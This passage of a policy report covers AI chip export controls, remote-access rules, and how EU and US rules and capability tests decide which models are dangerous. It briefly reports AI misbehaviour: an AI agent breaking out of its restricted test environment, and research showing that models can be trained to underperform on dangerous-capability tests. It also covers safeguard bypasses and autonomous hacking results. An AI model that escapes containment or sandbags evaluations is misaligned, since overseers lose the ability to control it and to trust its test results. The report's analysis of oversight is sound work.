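The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial stake in the buyer or seller. It may test a sample of each shipment. Its engineers can confirm that a chip is an H200 with the stated performance, but their tests cannot show whether the buyer will use it to train a shopping assistant or a targeting system.

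On the military question, the rule relies on what exporters and buyers say. Exporters must obtain the buyer's screening procedures and confirm that no military user will have remote access. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not give undisclosed users models trained on the chips. The bureau says it will routinely check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate.

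A certificate carries more weight than an ordinary statement of peaceful purpose, because an exporter who knowingly lies can go to prison. But the Chinese buyer controls the data centre, so the American exporter can honestly certify a purpose that the buyer abandons a year later. The penalty is also a weak deterrent to a buyer in China, because American courts cannot reach it, although the bureau can refuse the buyer further licences.

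The rule treats the same company differently depending on where it wants the chips. Officials review a Chinese company's application for H200s in Shanghai case by case, but they presume denial if its Singapore subsidiary applies for the same chips. This makes some sense if the main aim is to control supply to China through shipments from the United States, but little sense as a way to detect military use, since American officials would probably find a data centre in Singapore easier to inspect than one in Shanghai.

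### November 2026: the customers of a data centre

Until November 2026 Chinese companies could also avoid the licence requirement by renting chips. The bureau had required licences since 2023 for advanced chips sold to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever the buyer was, but a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could buy the chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing. The bureau confirmed the 2023 requirement in May 2026, after it had stopped enforcing a broader Biden-era rule and exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes the guidance, and Holland & Knight (2026) lists the categories of chip it covers.

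The bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) took up the separate question of whether access to an AI model is an export, after a government letter that June.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export chips if the exporter knows they are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case. The rule refers to "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order has replaced the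 term "Artificial Intelligence".

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach it. The newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 would be enough.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.79 million hours of H800 time. An H800 has the same TPP as an H100. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's larger cluster, 760 H800s would need about 3,670 hours, or five months, for the same run. A customer just below the limit could therefore train a strong model by 2024 standards, but it would fall behind companies with far larger clusters. The abandoned Biden-era rule would have let exporters send any one buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP a year under an exception for small amounts, according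 to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. A Chinese customer that rents 400 H100s in each of two linked centres uses about 12.6 million TPP, which is over the limit. The same customer could apparently stay below it by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips would be poor for training one large model, which requires constant data exchange between chips, but they could run a finished model for many users.

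Data centre owners or operators now also need a licence if their centre starts to supply Chinese customers above the limit after it receives its chips, even if they were not party to the original sale. Centres that already did so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers more likely than most countries to pass them on. Companies there with American headquarters are exempt if exporters file reports.

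#### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement for data centres does not cover "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or videos. The bureau's reason is that "these functions do not pose the same national security threat". A Chinese company can therefore rent far more than 760 H100s to recommend videos without triggering the rule, but the same chips would need a licence if the company used them to train a chatbot.

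This brings a purpose test into a rule that otherwise depends on performance and ownership. It helps businesses that need a lot of computing power for ordinary services, and it spares officials from reviewing applications for uses such as shopping sites. But a company like ByteDance, which develops both video recommendations and the Doubao chatbot, can switch rented chips from one job to the other without moving them. The two kinds of software have also become more alike. In 2025 Kuaishou, another Chinese video company, described a recommender called OneRec that generates its suggestions with an architecture similar to a chatbot's.

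If the customer switched to a use that needs a licence, the operator would come back under the rule. But the operator can see the customer's power use and network traffic more easily than its software. An operator who receives a plausible statement from the customer and notices no warning signs may have no "knowledge" in the legal sense, so whether the licence requirement applies could depend on the customer's honesty.

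The stated reason for the exception is also open to question. The bureau lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI, and a recommender decides what millions of people see. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok partly because members feared China could manipulate the app's recommendations. The officials who wrote the rule may think chips add little to that danger, since such a company can already run its recommender on other hardware, but they do not make that argument in the rule's introduction.

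### Did civilian declarations hold?

Court cases show that some buyers and middlemen lied about where chips were going. The cases have reached different stages, and a charge is only an allegation.

| Case | Declaration at issue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Shipping papers that misdescribed H100s and H200s and hid their destination | Guilty plea, October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | A supposed property company that allegedly bought chips for China and shipped them through other countries | Charges, November 2025 |
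| Server sales in Singapore | Alleged false statements to suppliers about who would use the servers | Fraud charges against three men, February 2025 |
| Super Micro servers, New York | An alleged scheme to send servers to China through a company in South-East Asia | Charges against three people, March 2026 |

In the Texas case, the company and its owner admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In the New York case, prosecutors, who did not charge the American server maker Super Micro itself, alleged that the defendants set up dummy servers for inspectors to find while the real ones went to China. If so, even a physical visit would have failed to expose a false end-user statement.

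These cases cannot show how often buyers lie, because prosecutors learn of only some schemes. People outside the trade also know little about how many chips are smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

#### The Megaspeed inquiry

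Megaspeed, which rents out computing power from Singapore, split off from a Chinese video game company in 2023 and became a large buyer of Nvidia chips. American and Singaporean authorities have looked into its business. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang of Megaspeed helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information's article on the drafting of the November rule, *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, put related chip sales to China at more than $7 billion. These are press allegations, and Nvidia has said its own checks found no diversion.

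Whether anyone broke the law depends on where Megaspeed's chips went and who controlled the company. If the chips stayed in South-East Asia and Chinese companies rented them, that was generally lawful before the November rule. Sending them to China without a licence would have been a crime. If Megaspeed was Chinese-controlled all along, its suppliers would have needed licences wherever it put the chips. Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company, but it is registered in Singapore, and investigators would have to trace its owners to establish whether it was legally Chinese-controlled.

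#### Military users

Most smuggled chips probably end up with commercial companies and universities, so smuggling alone does not prove military use. The evidence of military use comes mainly from Chinese procurement records and research papers. In 2022 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records, nearly all designed by American companies. Reuters found tenders in early 2024 showing that military institutes and universities had obtained small numbers of Nvidia chips after the first controls began. The tenders did not show that Nvidia or its approved dealers had made the sales.

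Chinese military researchers have also used commercial models. In a 2024 paper, a group that included members of the Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a military intelligence system built on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the researchers already had the weights. Meta replied that the group had used a single, outdated model. The paper shows that military researchers adapted a civilian product and tested it, but not that any army unit relied on it.

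The DeepSeek case shows how a sincere civilian declaration can become outdated. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. Moolenaar acknowledged that there was no public sign at the time that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek's technology. American officials now say the military uses it. Nvidia could have asked every question the rules required and still concluded that DeepSeek was an ordinary commercial customer.

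### Objections and replies

Nvidia has argued that the Chinese military has no need of its chips and would not rely on American technology that Washington could cut off. The company also called the military's purchases small and old. The records that researchers have found also show small numbers, but public tenders leave out secret purchases. Small purchases also point to a limit of the thresholds, because if a few ordinary chips are enough for a particular weapon, as Gupta and Reddie argue, rules about large clusters will not stop that weapon. The stronger case for such rules is that they slow the training of general models, which an army could use for many tasks.

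In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%, while Chinese rivals had gained customers and a reason to improve. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, in effect replied a month later, telling Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far too few to replace Nvidia's. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Both sides may be right, since controls can hold back Chinese AI companies now and strengthen Chinese chip makers later.

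The November rule has drawn more specific complaints. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier data centre deals "contestable", because companies had rented chips to Chinese customers when the bureau's published advice allowed it. The firm also urges companies to comment on how the bureau will add up computing power across linked sites. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, although the rule is already in force.

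The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote access rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, said they had never seen a bureau rule that the bureau did not write. That does not make the rule wrong, but the bureau's staff will have to interpret terms that others chose, including the exception for recommender systems.

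China's government objects to these controls. Its foreign ministry accused the United States in October 2022 of abusing export controls to block Chinese companies, and Chinese officials have since said repeatedly that the United States stretches national security to cover ordinary trade. A Chinese hospital or weather service does lose access to chips because of what an army might do with them. American officials can reply that they cannot reliably tell civilian buyers from military ones, and that the January rule now lets civilian buyers apply. China has not always welcomed that offer, and Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs authorities had told agents not to let the H200 in.

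China has adopted similar methods. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Officials would refuse applications for military users and consider those for advanced chips case by case. Under a trade truce, China suspended this measure and the United States suspended its restrictions on the subsidiaries of listed companies.

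## How AI rules decide which models are dangerous

Lawmakers have no measure of an AI model's danger comparable to a chip's processing performance, so they have relied on the purpose a company states for its system, the computing power used to train it, or the results of tests in which the model attempts dangerous tasks. Each of these criteria brings a different set of models under the rules.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

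The European Union's AI Act, which has been taking effect in stages since 2024, sorts most AI systems by *intended purpose*. The Act defines this as the use that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The provider declares the purpose, but a regulator can take it from an advertisement as well as from the manual. If the manual rules out recruitment but the provider's brochure advertises the system for ranking job applicants, the provider cannot rely on the manual alone.

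The EU AI Act bans a few purposes, such as inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. It classes others as "high-risk", including recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring and border control. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and plan for misuse they can reasonably foresee. These duties apply to software that identifies strangers from camera footage, but not to software that uses the same technique to group holiday photographs by face.

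A general chatbot has no single purpose, so it usually falls outside the high-risk list. If an employer sets one up to rank job applicants, the Act treats the employer as the provider of a high-risk system. The employer then has the provider's duties, but officials will learn of the change only if they look at the employer.

Two exemptions in the EU AI Act also depend on purpose. One covers AI systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. A military purpose therefore removes regulation under the Act, whereas it adds regulation under export control. If a company sells the same system to banks and to an army, the Act covers the system but not the army's use of it. If the army lent a surveillance program to the police, the Act would cover the police's use.

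The other exemption covers systems and models that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development. A protein model that a university trains for its own experiments qualifies, but a chatbot does not qualify merely because scientists use it. The European export exemption that Fouchier tried to use for his bird flu paper leaves more room for mixed aims, because it covers research directed *primarily* at new knowledge.

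### The EU's capability category

ChatGPT became popular while legislators were negotiating the Act, and they added rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. All providers of these models have some duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

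The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its systemic-risk tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for instance because of its test results or its number of business users. Providers of models in this tier must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Publishing the weights does not release providers from these duties.

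| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on forbidden purposes |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of those models |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Most high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys, originally due in August 2027 |

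EU lawmakers agreed on the two postponements in 2026, so most of the Act's purpose test does not yet apply. Its capability test already applies to the developers of frontier models.

### American definitions

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general model that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. The definition did not require military involvement, so the order used "dual-use" in the looser sense of a useful technology that can also be used for harm.

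A model met the order's definition even if its developer supplied it with safeguards. The order classified a model by what it could do in its most dangerous configuration, as the missile regime classifies a rocket. But whether a developer had to report to the government depended on how many operations were used to train the model. The interim thresholds were more than 10^26 operations for most models and more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Gupta and Reddie point out that the order was justified by harmful effects but used an input to decide which companies had to report. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

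A week earlier, the outgoing administration had issued an export control on model weights. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that any transfer abroad, even to a trusted company in an allied country, increased the risk of theft or diversion. The rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials would consider the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security.

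The control exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best published model, because a licence cannot protect a capability that anyone can download. A developer's obligations could therefore change when a competitor released a strong open-weight model.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the framework. A rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. Gupta and Reddie note that the Commerce Department justified the reversal by citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy, without discussing how dangerous the models were. They argue that a rule is easy to bargain away when nobody has defined the harm it should prevent. The government had already restricted two particular models through its June 2026 export order to Anthropic.

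California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and other later training. Their developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally gives 15 days.

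| Rule | Trigger | Consequence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended purpose | Risk management, records, human oversight | Due from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Advanced capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Testing, incident reports, security | In force |
| US order of 2023 | Dangerous capability; reports above 10^26 | Reports to the government | Revoked |
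| US control on weights | Closed model above 10^26 | Export licence | Removed without enforcement |
| California | Above 10^26 | Published safety information, incident reports | In force |
| New York | Similar to California | Similar, with faster reports | Due from January 2027 |

### Why the rules count operations

A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will need before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists. The total is also fairly easy to estimate. Training software splits text into word fragments called *tokens*. For each token the computer passes once through the model to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, and then makes a return pass to correct the parameters, which takes about four. This gives the approximation

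C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek's V3 was one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024, yet by this estimate its main training run reached only a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Its design saved computing power by leaving most of the parameters unused at each step. The thresholds count the operations used in training, and developers keep learning to get more capability from the same number of operations.

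The thresholds are still high in absolute terms. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of full speed would need 29 days to reach 10^25 operations and almost ten months to reach 10^26. Few organisations can reach these thresholds by accident, and those that can have lawyers and staff to handle the paperwork.

Developers can also improve a model cheaply after the main training run. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that many of these improvements, such as better prompts or access to software tools, raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training operations would have. Most cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Users can make some of these improvements themselves, and a count of the developer's operations would not include those.

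Gupta and Reddie raise a more basic objection, that small specialised systems can also serve as weapons. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on boards roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, contains images for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A threshold of 10^25 operations would miss both the Ukrainian models and software trained on Zhousidun.

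This is a good reason not to treat a compute threshold as a test of military danger in general. It is a weaker objection to the EU's narrower use of the threshold, which is to select general models that deserve closer examination. A drone's vision software cannot teach a novice to culture a pathogen, so a rule aimed at that danger need not cover the drone.

### Testing with safeguards off

A tester can examine a model with its safeguards on, as customers receive it, or ask the developer to switch them off. Tests with safeguards on show what an ordinary user can obtain, while tests with them off show what the model could do for someone who stole the weights or got past the refusals. For an open-weight model, results with safeguards on soon become irrelevant.

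The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) turned safeguards off for its hardest hacking test so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, which took place on a *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path deliberately left for the model to find, and its security was stronger. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

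| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

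A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs may still fail sometimes. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time, so the result is strong evidence that the rate is higher than 78% under the same conditions. Those conditions made the attacks easier, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. A company whose staff watched for intruders and cut them off would be harder to attack, but many companies do not have such staff.

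### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models by risk under its own Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI, a model reaches "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws (*zero-days*) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches "Critical" if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

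Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model reached the Critical level. By the release on 4 September 2026, it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, according to a statement quoted by the blogger Goryachev. The model had found two zero-days during testing. AISI later concluded that results on the Zero Energy range supported the rating for both Astra models. That range corresponds closely to the second way of reaching the threshold.

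Other tests gave mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports large gains between the two generations, but neither model solved any of the company's hardest challenges.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
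| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best of all on the hard ones. The labels evidently describe what people find difficult, and models have different strengths. A rule that used "solves medium challenges" as its threshold would therefore not set a lower bar than one that used "solves hard challenges".

The choice of test also matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of hacking problems, up from its predecessor's 78.5%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version made only from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the older ones may have been in the model's training data. Either way, once a model scored 100%, the original test could no longer distinguish it from stronger models.

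OpenAI released Astra despite the rating because it judged the safeguards strong enough. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the company can notice a series of them. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to users it has flagged as high-risk. The refusal rate alone is not enough to judge how safe the whole service is.

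### Why a failed test proves little

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but an attacker might still succeed with it. A model that can break into a network one time in ten would fail ten runs in a row about 35% of the time, and testers might then report that it lacked the ability. A criminal who made twenty attempts with the same model would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

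Testers can also miss a capability if they give the model too little time, poor tools or unhelpful instructions. Users have months to find better tools and instructions. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI measures the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes reliably. The institute set a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it made its estimates, and a model with a larger budget might do better.

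That measure also shows how quickly a negative result can go out of date. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. Three months later it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year, and newer models have since exceeded that projection.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers could instruct or train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while it kept its normal scores on other tests. A company could do the same to stay below a legal threshold, and an outside tester who saw only the model's answers would have trouble noticing.

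If a model breaks into a network during a test, it clearly has that capability, but a failed test shows only that particular testers, with particular tools and a fixed budget, did not bring the capability out. A regulator who relies on tests should record the conditions of every failure and repeat the test when those conditions change.

If testing misses a capability in a closed model, the developer can often limit the damage by adjusting its filters, but nobody can recall copies of open weights. AISI found that in 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in its cyber tests, and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in capability. If they do, tests with safeguards off will show the capabilities of models that anyone can download.

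### Limiting models by how well they predict text

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by another measure, *perplexity*, which scores how well a model predicts text. Most training consists of this kind of prediction, and Pachocki regards other techniques mainly as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces.

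The score comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens that actually follow. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ), and perplexity = e^loss

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and so on. If a model gives four successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Raising the second and fourth probabilities to 1/2 and 1/4 would reduce the perplexity to about 2.8, and a lower perplexity is better.

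On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, suggested in *People must remain in control of the future* that the measure be used to set shared limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued that only shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. In September OpenAI had itself suspended the training and testing of its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of its restricted test environment. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the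 rules.

Unlike a count of operations, perplexity would reflect the improvement when a company trains more efficiently and gets a better model from the same number of operations. Perplexity also gives a continuous scale, whereas results on a hacking test tend to jump from failure to success.

Perplexity scores are harder to compare across companies. The blogger thezvi (2026) objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score depends on the training data and on how each model splits text. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another splits it into 200 with an average loss of 2.4, the second has the higher perplexity (11.0 against 7.4) but the lower total loss (480 against 500), so it predicts the text better. Auditors could correct for this by measuring every model's loss per character on the same hidden text.

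A more serious problem is that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Thezvi notes that OpenAI's published perplexity scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its products improved enormously. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have stopped very little of that progress.

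On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised three objections to basing a limit on loss, the first being that loss does not reliably track capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the figures behind the first objection. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

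Kaplan also objects that a developer could respond by changing its training in ways that worsened the loss figure without weakening the model. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it found evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

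Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, made a first estimate of the size of the loophole in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He analysed 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using a statistical model to separate the effect of perplexity on capability scores from the effect of release date. Models with the same perplexity improved by 6.9 points a year, while the open-weight frontier as a whole improved by 13.3.

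A cap on perplexity would have left about 52% of the progress untouched, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. Ivanov does not know whether the result holds for closed models. Companies under a cap would also move money and staff into the methods it did not cover, so progress could be faster than the estimate suggests. In Ivanov's extreme example of gaming, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be highly capable.

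Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about whether reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that pretraining created or adds new ones. Ivanov's estimate suggests that both pretraining and reinforcement learning matter. A perplexity limit could still be useful, since one that halved the pace of progress might be worthwhile. But a regulator who used perplexity alone would be measuring a model before its developer had finished training it.

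### Rules on use or rules on capability

Use-based rules can cover harms that don't depend on a model's scale. A small program that wrongly cuts off people's welfare payments can ruin lives, and no compute threshold would cover it. Use-based rules also avoid regulating the many customers who use a powerful model to draft letters. A ban on inferring employees' emotions at work applies to any future method, so it can stay relevant as technology changes, as the Biological Weapons Convention has.

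Rules based on how a model is used work only if someone can see the use. Hospitals and banks keep records and can expect inspectors, but a criminal with a stolen model does not register an intended purpose. General models make this worse because millions of customers decide how to use them, out of officials' sight. Once officials learn of a cyberattack, they can punish the attacker but cannot undo the damage. The EU's defence exemption also leaves armies' own use of AI to national governments.

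Rules on capability apply earlier than rules on use, and to far fewer people. A handful of companies train frontier models, and they can test a model, protect its weights and build safeguards before anyone uses it. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before OpenAI launched it. A rule on use could not have produced a warning then, because the model had no users yet.

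The strongest objection to judging models by capability is that dangerous capabilities are often useful too. A security team wants a model that can break into its own network so it can fix the weaknesses first. Few countries needed large rockets, but almost every organisation with a computer network could benefit from a model like Astra. A strict limit would keep it from defenders while attackers waited for an open-weight equivalent. This is a better argument against banning capable models than against testing them, since testing imposes little on defenders and helps them learn what to prepare for.

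Gupta and Reddie try to combine the two approaches in a definition of AI "weaponization". It covers the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or gain a decisive advantage in conflict, and also an "objective immediate capability" to do so, whatever the developer intended. They would measure capability with regularly updated tests instead of compute. Their definition excludes, for example, a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining before it could recognise military targets, but it would include a model that needs only trivial changes.

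That boundary works for specialised software, because retraining takes data, money and time that an inspector might notice. A general model can switch from finding flaws for a defender to finding them for an attacker when given a new instruction, without any change to its weights. Under the definition, a system that can generate zero-day exploits counts as a weaponised capability, so GPT-6 Astra would probably qualify from its release, even for customers who bought it to protect their networks.

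## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released one model as two products, one for the public with safeguards and one for selected customers without some of them. Three days later, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either product, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

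### One model in two forms

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of companies and organisations that defend computer networks or maintain critical software, an arrangement it called Project Glasswing. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic would not offer that ability to the public until it had stronger safeguards.

By June, Anthropic thought it had the safeguards it needed. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, describes them as "two configurations" of one new model. Fable 5 came with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers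 instead. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 was released without the hacking classifiers.

The announcement also reported test results for the safeguards. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks, without finding one. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic thought nobody could rule out such methods completely, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for its staff to notice first. To help its staff do this, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days.

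### The order and its withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time Anthropic had to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Bloomberg reported that the letter threatened criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

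Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Over 100 approved US companies and agencies |
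| From 1 July | The public, with an extra classifier | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

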